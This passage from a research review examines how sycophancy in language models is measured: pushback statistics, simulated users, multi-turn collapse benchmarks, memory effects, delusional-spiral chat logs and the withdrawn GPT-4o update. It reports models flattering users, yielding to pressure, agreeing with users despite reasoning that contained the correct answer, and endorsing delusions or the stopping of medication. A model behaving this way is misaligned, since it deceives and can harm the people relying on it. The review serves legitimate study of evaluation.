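Another problem is that the classifier scored whole conversations, so its scores don't show whether the pushback came before the sycophancy. Claude may have flattered the user first, and the user may have objected to the flattery. Conversations with pushback are probably also longer, which gives Claude more opportunities to be sycophantic. Pushback also adds a way for Claude to be marked as sycophantic, because one of the classifier's criteria is whether Claude kept its position when challenged.

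It can also be hard to tell whether a model is yielding or has learned something new. If a user replies "I should have said that he's apologised twice", different advice may be reasonable. Anthropic counts "a flood of one-sided detail" as pushback, but such detail may well contain relevant facts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the conversations and had to make this distinction, though staff checked a small set of its grades by hand on conversations that users had agreed to share. Rehani and colleagues found that language models exaggerated some differences between sycophantic and challenging chatbots, so the grader may have done the same.

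Anthropic's explanation is that training Claude to be helpful and empathetic makes it harder for the model to stay neutral when a user pushes back and it has heard only one side. The company used the patterns of pushback it found to train newer models. These were less sycophantic in its stress tests, but Anthropic acknowledges that it can't attribute the improvement to this training. The best evidence that pushback causes sycophancy still comes from controlled experiments. Combined with the observational figures, these experiments make it likely that pushback causes some sycophancy in real use, but the effect could be much smaller than nine percentage points.

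### Most sycophantic conversations contain no pushback

Anthropic's figures fill in the formula for the rate of bad replies, with whole conversations in place of single replies. If users push back in about 15% of conversations, the calculation is:

0.15 × 18% + 0.85 × 9% = 2.7% + 7.65% = 10.35%

Of every 1,000 guidance conversations, about 104 would be sycophantic, and around 77 of those would contain no pushback. That is roughly three quarters.

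This is only an approximation. The total of 10.35% is higher than the 9% that Anthropic published, and rounding alone can't account for the difference. The 15% may be an average that gives every domain equal weight, so the true share of conversations with pushback could be lower. If it were about 11%, rounding could explain the rest of the gap, and about 80% of sycophantic conversations would contain no pushback. For half of the sycophantic conversations to contain pushback, users would have to push back in a third of all conversations.

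Training a model to be completely unmoved by pushback would therefore prevent only a small share of sycophantic conversations. Even if pushback caused the whole difference between 9% and 18%, it would account for about 14 extra sycophantic conversations per 1,000 conversations, or 13% of all the sycophantic ones.

The same calculation suggests that pushback is not the main reason for the high sycophancy rate in relationship conversations. If the overall rates of 18% with pushback and 9% without it applied there, pushback in 21% of conversations would give a sycophancy rate of about 11%, far below the observed 25%. Pushback might have a much stronger effect in relationship conversations than elsewhere, but the user's one-sided opening account seems at least as likely to matter.

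A test like *SycEval*, which looks only at what happens after an objection, misses all of this. Tests that score the first reply come closer to capturing it. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) adapts *ELEPHANT* in this way, using 1,000 of its forum posts by people who were in the wrong. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), human participants discuss a decision with a chatbot, which counts as sycophantic if it offers more considerations for the participant's initial leaning than against it. Neither study requires the user to object.

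First-reply tests alone still can't show how often deployed models are sycophantic. A set of posts by people who were all in the wrong gives a model far more chances to validate someone wrongly than ordinary requests do. Results may also depend on how the researcher reaches the model. The access-modes study sent identical prompts through the models' public chat interfaces and through the programming interfaces that developers use to connect models to their own software, and its title reports that sycophancy differed between the two. Many laboratory tests use only the programming interface.

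The three-quarters estimate applies to personal guidance, which made up only about 6% of the conversations Anthropic sampled. Questions about code or homework may get factual answers that leave little room for flattery, so a larger share of the failures there could come after the user objects.

### How people object in chat logs

Public chat logs show what users write when a reply disappoints them. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied two large collections of these logs, WildChat and LMSYS, and labelled every user turn after the first in 109 conversations. WildChat users had free access to OpenAI's GPT models in exchange for sharing their logs, while LMSYS users were mostly comparing models on a public website.

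They sorted negative feedback into four kinds. A user might rephrase the request, point out an error, point out an error and say how to correct it, or ask for something the reply left out. Only the second and third necessarily involve telling the model it was wrong. One of their examples, "Could you label y-axis in this plot?", implies that the first plot wasn't good enough but puts hardly any social pressure on the model.

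Feedback, most of it negative, appeared in 30 of the 34 second user turns from WildChat, 43 of the 74 from LMSYS, and nearly every turn from the fifth onwards. Anthropic's 15% is much lower, probably because its definition of pushback is narrower, though the users and models also differ. The share of conversations "under pressure" could therefore be anywhere from about 15% to nearly all of them, depending on whether a request for a missing label counts. A model should usually comply with such a request, so a researcher who used the higher figure to estimate how often models yield would count many helpful responses as failures.

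Refusals were rare in these logs, at about 2.5% of replies in LMSYS and under 1% in WildChat, and they were no more common before negative feedback than elsewhere. Tests in which a user keeps pressing a model that has refused, or uses persuasion to get something improper, therefore represent unusual conversations. They may still be worth running, because a few harmful replies can matter more than many slightly disappointing ones, but the rates they measure are weak evidence of how models behave with typical users.

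Some users also applied pressure through praise. Liu and colleagues found that people tended to praise replies that went along with improper requests, and some LMSYS users did so to encourage the model to continue. Tests that use only disagreement omit this kind of pressure. The replies in these logs also came from fairly old models. Many in LMSYS came from Vicuna-13B, a small open model, and those in WildChat came from 2023 versions of GPT. People may object to different things now that models make fewer obvious mistakes.

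In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) tried to make scripted rebuttals more like real disagreement. They gave multiple-choice questions to several models, found cases where two models disagreed, and used one model's answer to challenge the other's. Some challenges were formal and included all, some or none of the challenger's reasoning, while others were brief, casual remarks such as "The answer should be C."

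Models accepted a competing answer more often when a user raised it in a follow-up than when they had to choose between the two answers side by side. This supports the idea that models respond to the fact that a user objects, as well as to the user's argument. Models also gave way more readily to casual objections than to formal ones, even when the casual ones offered almost no justification. If real objections are mostly casual, tests with formal rebuttals may underestimate how often models yield.

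However, the formal and casual challenges differed in more than tone. Only the formal ones included instructions to take the earlier analysis into account and to answer in a fixed format. A reminder of the earlier analysis could easily make a model more likely to keep its answer, and Gupta and colleagues also found that moving a formatting instruction could raise or lower yielding. It therefore isn't clear that the informal wording caused the difference in yielding.

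### Simulated users and real ones in the same conversations

A rebuttal written in advance can't be adapted to what the model says. Many researchers therefore use a simulated user, a language model that writes the person's messages as the conversation goes on. This makes conversations more natural, but it is an improvement only if the simulated user objects when a real one would.

*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compares simulated users' messages with real ones. Huang took WildChat conversations from April 2023 to July 2025 and selected assistant replies that clearly challenged or endorsed a position the user had stated as their own. The main sample has 855 challenges and 922 endorsements. For each, a simulator read the conversation up to that point and wrote the user's next message, or indicated that the user would not reply. Another model then labelled the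 real and simulated messages without being told which was which.

Huang's main measure is the stance gap, which compares how much each kind of user reacts to being contradicted:

stance effect = pushback rate after a challenge − pushback rate after an endorsement

stance gap = stance effect for simulated users − stance effect for real users

A simulator that pushed back ten percentage points too often in both situations would have a stance gap of zero, because the two errors cancel out. The stance gap therefore separates a simulator's sensitivity to disagreement from its overall tendency to object.

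| Pushback among users who replied | After a challenge | After an endorsement | Stance effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% | 12.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% | 0.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% | 8.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% | 17.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% | 19.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% | 6.4 |

Luna, the main simulator, pushed back equally often whether the assistant agreed or disagreed with it. Its stance gap was −12 points (95% confidence interval −17 to −8). Sol and the larger Claude models came closer to real users' stance effect but objected far more often than real users did. Haiku's overall rate of objection was closer to that of real users, but Huang tested the Claude models on only 200 conversations, too few to tell whether Haiku's stance effect differs from Luna's or from that of real users.

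The 20.5% figure for real users isn't a reliable estimate of how often people push back after disagreement, because Huang deliberately searched for clear challenges. In a random sample of 50 challenges, only 8–10% of users pushed back. The 20.5% also excludes people who ended the conversation. In a smaller sample of 300 conversations, where Huang counted those people as not pushing back, the rate after a challenge was 14.0%. Real users can easily leave after an unwelcome answer, but a script that always continues to the next rebuttal omits that response.

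The finding that Luna reacts less to disagreement than real users do is weaker than it looks from the headline figure, because it depends partly on what counts as pushback. Luna claimed that the assistant had misunderstood the request in 21.2% of its messages after a challenge, compared with 5.7% for real users. About half of the claims Huang had checked restated the original demand. Reclassifying a realistic share of these claims as pushback reduces the stance gap to between −8 and −5 points, and reclassifying all of them removes it.

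### Objecting to errors instead of disagreement

Luna's objections depended much more on whether the assistant was right. A model judged whether the assistant's position was correct in each conversation, and Huang then compared the pushback rates.

| Pushback among users who replied | Real users | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant challenges the user and is correct | 19.3% | 21.1% |
| Assistant challenges the user and is incorrect | 23.8% | 48.8% |
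| Assistant endorses the user and is correct | 7.2% | 16.2% |
| Assistant endorses the user and is incorrect | 12.2% | 58.1% |

Luna's behaviour is strangest in the last row, where the assistant agrees with a mistaken user. In one conversation, the user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole as seen from outside, because crossing the horizon takes forever and the hole evaporates first. The assistant agreed that an outside observer never sees the crossing. The real user then repeated the argument, but Luna, which was supposed to be playing that user, objected that the infinite time is only an artefact of the coordinate system. In a check of 20 such conversations, Luna corrected the user's own claim in 10, and no real user did.

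Huang concludes that a simulator like this tests fact-checking more than resistance to social pressure. Accepting a valid correction isn't yielding, so a model that gives in to everyone will look good whenever the simulated user is right. The test can reveal yielding only if the simulated user insists on something false or unreasonable when the model is right, as real people sometimes do because they are attached to their view.

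Luna, a simulated user, occasionally objects to correct positions. The published rates imply that somewhat less than half of its objections were to positions judged incorrect, compared with about 30% for real users. A test with Luna would therefore still contain many objections to correct positions, which a researcher could score separately. The distortion is greater for flattery, because a simulated user is quite likely to correct a model that wrongly agrees with it, while real users usually don't.

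A similar difference appears in *PRISM-X* (2026), which compares models' conversations with people and with simulated users. With people, the models were more sycophantic than the users, and each side's sycophancy encouraged the other's. Simulated users were more sycophantic than the models. They became highly sycophantic as soon as they had something to respond to, and the models became less sycophantic in return. A test with simulated users could therefore miss how real users and models reinforce each other's sycophancy.

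Huang tried two ways of improving Luna. Showing it how real users had responded in similar situations brought its overall rate of pushback closer to theirs but didn't make it more sensitive to disagreement. Telling it to use only knowledge that the user had shown, and to react to whether the assistant agreed, raised its stance effect to about the level of real users. But it still disputed incorrect challenges almost as often as before, and the instruction partly prescribed the behavior that Huang was testing for.

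Almost all of this evidence comes from models judging other models. The model that judged pushback also served as the Sol simulator and belonged to the same family as Luna. Its judgements agreed fairly well with those of Claude Opus 5.5, and 88% of the real messages it classified as pushback also had human labels for negative feedback. But it detected only about 45% of the disagreements in another public set, and the stance gap was near zero when a different Claude model judged 100 conversations. Judgements of correctness were even less reliable, and Huang had not planned that analysis in advance.

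The conversations were not randomised either, and Huang used different methods to find challenges and endorsements. In the largest batch found with a single method, the stance gap was −8 points instead of −12. The results are a good reason to check a simulator against real users before relying on it, but they don't justify assuming that every simulator shares Luna's faults.

### Simulated customers in agent tasks

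Two studies used people instead of simulated customers in *τ-bench*, a widely used test of customer-service agents. In each task, the customer has a goal, such as returning an order or changing a flight, and the agent must use software tools to achieve it while following the company's policies. The agent succeeds if it leaves the database in the required state and, when the task calls for it, gives the customer the right information.

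*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people playing the customer in 165 tasks with 31 simulators. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. Most simulators made the agent's job easier. They tended to give all their details at once, and they stayed polite. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns as the customer, compared with 15.3% for people. It also changed its approach in 19.1% of turns, compared with 8.4% for people.

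Real customers used more accusatory language than simulated ones. One real customer complained, "This is ridiculous... why can't you just waive the fees", while simulated customers often offered another way to proceed. If an agent never faces an angry customer in testing, a high score can't show that it would refuse to break the rules to placate one.

These results seem to conflict with Huang's, in which most simulators pushed back more than real users did, but the settings and measures differ. Huang's simulators were discussing the user's own opinions, while the simulated customers were trying to complete an assigned task. A polite correction counts as pushback but contains no accusatory words. A simulator that argues too much about facts could easily also complain too little about service.

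*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that simulated users in such tests also cannot give up their goal. A real customer who wants a refund may give up, accept a voucher or take their business elsewhere, but a simulated customer instructed to get a refund will keep trying. Its persistence therefore reflects the instructions more than any reaction to the agent.

Simulated users can predict an agent's average success rate well but be far off for some groups of tasks. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, chose 18 retail tasks on which a GPT-4o agent had succeeded 50% of the time on average with simulated customers. With participants in the United States, it succeeded 45.2% of the time. But on tasks where it had always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people, and on those where it had succeeded 60% of the time,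 that fell to 39.0%. Across difficulty levels, the gap between the two rates averaged 15.1 points.

Some of the improvement on the hardest tasks was to be expected, because the researchers selected tasks the agent had failed five times out of five, and some of those failures were probably bad luck. This can't explain why the agent did worse with people on the moderately difficult tasks. Results also depended on which model played the customer. On the full set of 115 retail tasks, the same agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9% across these models.

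Simulated success rates matched real ones less closely for some groups of users than for others. The average difference was 11.7 points for white speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Correcting every simulated score by the same amount would still give misleading predictions for some groups.

Simulated customers may also mislead developers about why agents fail. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They judged the agent solely responsible for 48.9% of the simulated failures, but only 24.5% of the failures with people. Most of the other failures with people began with the customer, for example through a misunderstanding or an incomplete instruction. A developer who looked only at simulated failures might concentrate on the agent's execution and neglect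 its ability to recover when customers are unclear.

The human data in these comparisons also have limits. The participants were playing a role and had no order of their own to lose, so genuine customers might be angrier, more persistent or quicker to leave. Zhou and colleagues also counted reactions such as accusations by matching words and phrases across whole conversations, so the counts don't show what provoked those reactions.

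Both studies used a single agent in their main comparisons with people, so they can't show whether simulated customers would rank several agents correctly. Zhou and colleagues recommend testing many agents with simulators first, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds.

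## What changes when pressure lasts through a long conversation?

A two-turn test ends with the model's reply to the user's first objection. A real user who wants a different answer can object again and keep adding details that favour their side. The product may also save facts about the user from earlier conversations and give them to the model before a new one starts. With every turn, the model also sees more of its own earlier replies, and it tends to stay consistent with them.

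A model's tendency to stay consistent with its earlier replies can help it keep a correct answer under pressure, but it can also lead the model to keep agreeing with a user after ten turns of agreement.

### Measuring when a model yields and how often it reverses

*Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) introduced SYCON-Bench, an early test with 500 scripted conversations of five turns each. Its "Turn of Flip" score is the average turn at which a model first departs from the position it should hold, so higher is better. Its "Number of Flip" score is the average number of times the model changes position from one reply to the next. If a model holds firm for two turns, yields on the third, recovers on the fourth and yields again on the fifth, its first flip is at turn 3 and it flips three times.

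The second measure helps distinguish yielding from instability. In the debate part of the test, the researchers told each of 17 models which side to argue, and the user then sent the same message of disagreement four times without giving reasons. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct changed sides an average of 2.63 times out of a possible four. A model that gave in and kept its new position would have changed sides once, so this small model was probably reacting to almost any new message.

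Models that did well in one kind of conversation could do badly in another. In the debates, GPT-4o first flipped at turn 4.67 on average, and Gemma-2-9b-it at turn 3.25. When the user defended a stereotype instead, Gemma lasted longer, flipping at turn 2.36 against GPT-4o's 1.23. Unlike the stereotype conversations, the debates included an instruction to argue one side, so the debate scores also partly reflect how well a model follows that instruction.

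### Twenty-five turns with a user who never gives in

*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses two of SYCON-Bench's scenarios but replaces the script with a simulated user who can argue for up to 25 turns. In one scenario, the opening question assumes something false, such as that traffic lights detect waiting cars by their weight. In the other, the user asks for advice based on a stereotype. A judge model scores each reply from 0, for a collapse, to 4, for a firmly correct position. A reply counts as a collapse only if it asserts the false belief or the stereotype as a general truth, so partial concessions don't count.

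| Conversations in which the model had collapsed | False belief, by turn 5 | False belief, by turn 25 | Stereotype, by turn 5 | Stereotype, by turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The false-belief columns include between two and eight questions per model that it got wrong in its first reply, before any pressure.

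These four models keep the same order from turn 5 to turn 25 in both scenarios, although a one-point difference between Gemini and DeepSeek means little with 100 conversations each. A five-turn test would have ranked them adequately, but its gaps between them would have been misleading. On stereotypes, GPT-5.6 Terra looks perfect and clearly better than Claude Sonnet 5 after five turns, but the two are practically level after 25.

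The rise between turn 5 and turn 25 could occur even if a model's resistance stayed constant. A model with a 5% chance of collapsing after each objection would have collapsed in about 19% of conversations by turn 5 and 71% by turn 25, because it would have faced more objections. A better check for weakening resistance is whether the chance of collapse rises in later turns among conversations in which the model hasn't yet collapsed.

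After turn 5, Claude had not collapsed in 58 of the conversations on false beliefs, and it collapsed in 20 of them (34%) over the next five turns. After turn 20, 28 remained, and it collapsed in two (7%) over the last five turns. The corresponding figures for GPT-5.6 Terra are 27% and 17%. The risk of collapse therefore fell for both models, probably because they had already collapsed on the questions where they were weakest. Gemini's risk rose at first. It had collapsed in about half of its conversations by turn 5, and it collapsed in 42 of the remaining 49 by turn 10. Repeated pressure may weaken some models much more than others, though a model could also weaken on individual questions without its overall risk rising.

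Few real users argue for 25 turns. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) report in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* that interactions in WildChat average only 2.5 turns. If the model with a constant 5% risk met users who each had a one-in-three chance of objecting again whenever it held firm, it would collapse with about 7% of the users who objected at all, compared with 71% in the long test. To estimate how often a model collapses in deployment, a researcher would need to know how many users make a second objection, a third and so on, and how the model responds to each.

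The simulated user is also more stubborn than most people. Tang and colleagues instructed it never to concede or soften its claim and to bring a new argument every turn, and it can't leave the conversation as real users can. The high rates are therefore best read as results for an unusually determined user. Such users may be rare, but how a model responds to them could matter a great deal if the conversation is about, say, stopping a medication.

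The way the user argues also matters. DeepSeek V4 Pro had collapsed by turn 5 in 50% of the false-belief conversations with the simulated user, but in only 20% with SYCON-Bench's fixed script. When the simulated user was limited to four strategies from the script, the rate was 33%. Roughly 13 of the 30 points may therefore come from writing each message in response to the model, and the other 17 from having more strategies to choose from. The comparison covers only one model, but it suggests that a fixed script may overstate how much pressure a model can withstand.

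### Why models give way in a long argument

Yang and colleagues found that models yielded mostly on puzzles they could not solve. *SPINE* suggests that models may also yield when their reasoning still contains the correct position. Tang and colleagues examined four models whose reasoning was available and found the correct position there at the moment of collapse in 50% to 89% of cases, depending on the model and the scenario. In the conversation about traffic lights, DeepSeek's reasoning described agreement as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but its reply left the correction out.

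Sometimes a model works out the right answer in its written reasoning and agrees with the user anyway. Ignorance alone can't easily explain these cases, although the written reasoning may not fully reflect what produced the answer. Extra reasoning helped on Yang and colleagues' hardest puzzles, but it may help less when the model has already found the right answer.

Emotional appeals were also more closely linked to concessions than in Yang and colleagues' tests. The judge's score for the model's position fell after 44.3% of emotional messages, compared with 20.0% of flawed logical arguments and 25.6% of messages about credibility, such as claims that everyone knows the user is right. But the simulated user chose its own tactics and may have turned to emotion when the model already seemed close to conceding. Yang and colleagues assigned the emotion in advance, so their result is stronger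 evidence about whether emotion causes concessions, but it covers only emotional openings.

Claude Sonnet 5 played the simulated user, judged the replies and was one of the models under test. A human annotator agreed with its verdicts on 88 of 100 sampled turns. That is enough agreement to trust large differences, but the comparison between Claude and GPT-5.6 Terra would be more convincing with a different judge.

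The definition of collapse also leaves out some harmful replies. One model advised a traveller to act as if everyone in a country were out to get them, without stating the underlying stereotype. The judge did not count this as a collapse, even though following the advice could do more harm than hearing the stereotype repeated.

### Longer conversations without constant argument

*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) describes *SPINE*'s conversations as almost continuous cross-examination. The simulated user in *FIGS* sends five messages and behaves more like someone seeking help. It might share some work, mention anxiety about a performance review, or return to a request the model has refused. It follows a written plan of arguments and pressure for each turn, but adapts its messages to the model's replies.

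Unlike *ELEPHANT*, *FIGS* scores sycophancy separately from how well the model responds to the user's feelings. In one example, a user insists that the earth is flat and says that their peers have just humiliated them for believing it. A good reply says that the earth is round and also acknowledges the humiliation. Agreeing with the user would be a sycophancy failure, and lecturing them on physics while ignoring their distress would be a failure of support.

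Eight recent models were sycophantic in 26.2% to 64.4% of the 390 conversations designed to test for sycophancy. The most common failure was giving up a supported position under pressure, which happened in 33% of these conversations on average. No model made the opposite mistake of refusing to change its position when the user supplied good evidence, so the models that resisted pressure better were no less willing to accept good evidence, at least on this test.

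In *FIGS*, 94% of the sycophancy failures that the judge cited came after the first reply. This is limited evidence that sycophancy builds up, because four of the five replies come after the first, so 80% of failures would do so even if every reply were equally risky. Each scenario's plan also introduces its pressure gradually. High-severity scenarios, in which the user pressed repeatedly, were about as difficult as low-severity ones, in which the user accepted correction. However, the high-severity scenarios also had more serious consequences, which may have made the models more careful and hidden an effect of persistence.

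The system prompt changed the results more than almost anything else. A system prompt telling the models to prioritise accuracy cut Gemini 3.8 Flash's sycophancy rate from 64.4%, the highest of the eight models, to 7.4%. Kimi K3 had the highest rate under the new prompt, at 22.3%. A ranking from one system prompt may therefore not hold for a business that writes its own.

The same prompt also made Gemini colder. Gemini failed to respond properly to the user's feelings in 41.8% of the 110 conversations that tested this, up from 5.5%. A developer who measured only sycophancy would have seen a large improvement and missed this problem. Another prompt, which asked for warmth as well as accuracy, reduced Gemini's sycophancy to 24.9% without making the model colder. Pulipaka and colleagues wrote that prompt with their own scoring rules in mind, so it may work less well elsewhere.

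The researchers made two versions of each scenario and, when a trial model failed only one, kept that one, so the failure rates are not estimates for ordinary use. Like Parikh's selected scenes, the test is better suited to comparing models. When the researchers reran three models, the sycophancy rates moved by three to five points, but the models' order did not change.

In a medical test, sycophancy rates were much lower but also rose in multi-turn conversations. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) reports sycophancy in 6.99% of multi-turn responses and 2.53% of single-turn ones. Four of the five models were more sycophantic in the multi-turn setting, while the fifth, GPT-OSS-120B, stayed below 1% in both. Since such different tests agree, it is fairly likely that longer exchanges also increase sycophancy in deployment, but the size of the increase depends heavily on the model and the questions.

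### When the model already knows the user

A long history with a user can affect a model's answer even if the user doesn't insist on anything. Jain and colleagues asked 38 students to use a study chatbot for two weeks instead of their usual one. The students sent an average of 90 queries each, about everyday matters such as coursework, writing and health. The researchers then gave five models ten requests for advice, adapted from forum posts in which readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't even suggest that the user had done something wrong.

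The models answered each request with no history, with a student's full conversation history, and with a memory profile that summarizes what the history reveals about the student.

| Model | Sycophantic without history | Change with full history (points) | Change with memory profile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |
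| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |

Gemini had the lowest sycophancy rate without history, but with a memory profile its rate would be around 75%, well above GPT 5.1's. This estimate is approximate because the changes come from a statistical model that adjusts for other factors, but the gap is large. Someone who chose between the two models by testing them on a blank account could therefore pick the more sycophantic one for a product with memory.

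Some of the effect does not depend on the particular user. Filling the conversation to the same length with unrelated synthetic chats made Llama 4 Scout 15 points more sycophantic and Gemini 9 points more. Long contexts also sometimes made Llama produce nonsense, which the researchers excluded, so its results need more caution than the other models'.

The short summary has a larger effect than the whole history it summarises, possibly because it came with an instruction to personalise the answer. Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may matter more than the information about the user. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) describes experiments that vary the two separately, and both seem to contribute. Changing the content from chat history to extracted memories multiplied sycophancy by 2.38 on science questions and 1.55 on moral ones, while changing the prompt multiplied it by 1.84 and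 1.31. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes another useful control, which gives the model a description of the wrong person. If sycophancy rises just as much, the model is reacting to having any profile, rather than to who the user is.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest failure rates. It tested 18 models with stored memories that included the user's beliefs or claims about themselves. The questions called for an objective answer, but the median model gave a sycophantic one on 97.8% of the 200 items. That figure is very far from a rate in ordinary use, because the researchers used an automated search to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail. They also gave each model three attempts at every item and counted a failure if any attempt was sycophantic. A model with a 60% chance of failing each time would fail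 at least once in three independent attempts 94% of the time.

When the researchers placed 150 of this test's questions at the end of longer conversations, models failed about as often as they did in a single turn. Developers can apparently find problems caused by memory with a single-turn test, provided that it includes realistic memories. In *SPINE*, by contrast, a short test missed most of the collapses that some models went on to have.

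Removing memories reduces sycophancy, but it also takes away information the models need. *PersistBench* also tested a filter that passed on only memories similar to the question. At its strictest setting, the filter cut the average sycophancy failure rate from 88% to 14%. But in cases that needed helpful memories, the rate at which models failed to use them properly rose from 20% to 97%. A test that scored only sycophancy would therefore give a better score to a product that remembered almost nothing about its users.

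Memory may have wider effects when an agent writes notes for its own future use. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) reports that once an agent rewrites a user's claim as guidance, the claim becomes harder to control and the agent applies it to other subjects. Agreeing once could then affect later tasks in which nobody pressures the agent.

### Chat logs from people who reported harm

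Some of the most serious reports from deployment concern delusional spirals, in which a person's false beliefs grow over long exchanges with a chatbot. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the chat logs of 19 people who were reportedly harmed psychologically by using a chatbot. The logs contain 391,562 messages, mostly from conversations with GPT-4o. A language model labelled the messages with the researchers' 28 categories, and it agreed with the majority of human raters on 77.9% of a validation sample.

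The researchers found signs of sycophancy in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages. But their definition is broad and includes summarising what the user has just said, which chatbots did in 36.3% of messages. More worryingly, chatbots attributed grand significance to users or their ideas in 37.5% of messages. These figures are not comparable with the much lower rates Anthropic found in ordinary guidance conversations, because the researchers counted messages instead of conversations and the users were selected for having had a bad experience.

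After a message from either side expressing romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. Such messages may keep people talking, or people who are already deeply involved may both write more and express more affection. Chatbots were also 7.4 times as likely to express romantic interest in the three messages after a user had done so. A pushback test would not include this behavior, because the chatbot was matching the user's emotion without any disagreement between them.

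Safeguards failed in some of these conversations. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages, and chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in only 56.4% of those cases. But the study can't establish that safeguards weakened as the conversations grew longer. That would require comparing these responses with responses to similar messages near the start of a conversation, ideally from the same model.

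How participants were selected further limits the conclusions. Many came from a support group for people harmed by chatbots, and the researchers left out logs that showed no evidence of delusions. The study also had no comparison group of people who had equally long conversations without harm. It therefore can't be used to estimate how often long conversations lead to delusions, or to tell whether one model is safer than another. It can show what a realistic test of such conversations should contain.

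Most of the conversations in these logs were short. The median was 14 messages, but a few very long conversations raised the average to about 82. Some people exchanged tens of thousands of messages over hundreds of conversations. One participant saved a message designed to preserve the chatbot's personality and pasted it into new conversations, where it served as a form of memory. A 25-turn test is longer than the typical conversation in these logs, but it leaves out the months of earlier exchanges that shaped those conversations.

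It is also unclear how much the chatbots caused the delusions. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) distinguishes two explanations. In one, the user and the chatbot strengthen each other's false beliefs. In the other, the user's beliefs would have developed in much the same way whatever the chatbot said. Agreement in a transcript is consistent with both. A laboratory test could therefore correctly predict that a model will endorse a delusion but provide little evidence about whether the endorsement makes the person worse.

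### Continuing a conversation that has already gone wrong

Anthropic runs a stress test in which a newer model continues conversations where earlier Claude models behaved sycophantically. These are real guidance conversations that users shared through Anthropic's feedback button. The newer model receives part of a conversation, reads the older model's replies as its own, and writes the next reply, a technique called prefilling. A grader then judges whether that reply is sycophantic.

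Claude tends to stay consistent within a conversation, so a frank reply is harder once it has flattered the user. In results published in April 2026, from tests under conditions Anthropic describes as deliberately adverse, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship guidance. Opus 4.7 and another new model, Claude Mythos Preview, also did better across all personal guidance.

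A long conversation can help a model as well as mislead it. In one conversation, a user asked whether their text messages seemed anxious and clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept changing its answer when the user pushed back. Opus 4.7 said that the messages themselves were not clingy, but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. This more careful answer was possible only because the user had already shared those thoughts.

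The stress test measures how often a model changes course after a conversation has already become sycophantic, not how often the model would start being sycophantic itself. Suppose model C starts flattering the user in 2% of ordinary conversations but continues 80% of the time when it inherits a flattering conversation. Model D starts in 10% of ordinary conversations but continues only 40% of the time. D would continue the flattery half as often as C in the stress test, even though it would start flattering users in five times as many ordinary conversations.

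The choice of conversations may also favour newer models. If some of the conversations came from Opus 4.6, that model was tested partly on examples selected for its own failures, while Opus 4.7 was tested only on failures by other models. A fairer comparison would use conversations that neither model had written. The examples come from people who used the feedback button, so they may differ from the much larger number of sycophantic conversations that nobody reported.

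These limits matter less for predicting how a new model will treat people who already have a long, flattering history with an old one. Companies often replace the model behind a chatbot while users keep their existing conversations, so in practice the new model inherits replies it didn't write. For someone already in the kind of spiral that Moore and colleagues studied, the new model's ability to change course may matter more than how rarely it would start such a spiral itself.

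## Why did testing before release miss the sycophantic GPT-4o update?

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users so heavily. OpenAI had run several kinds of checks before release. How strongly the episode suggests that testing fails to predict behaviour in use depends on what those checks measured.

### The release and the rollback

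According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt to reduce the damage. On Monday 28 April they began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

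CNN (2025) reported that users had been sharing screenshots of the model's over-the-top praise. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* describes more worrying replies, in which the model reassured people who said they had harmed animals or stopped taking their medication. According to OpenAI, the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

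The rollback removed the most obvious flattery, but the version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that staff called the withdrawn version HH and the restored one, released in late March, GG. Around the time of the rollback, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and these included GG.

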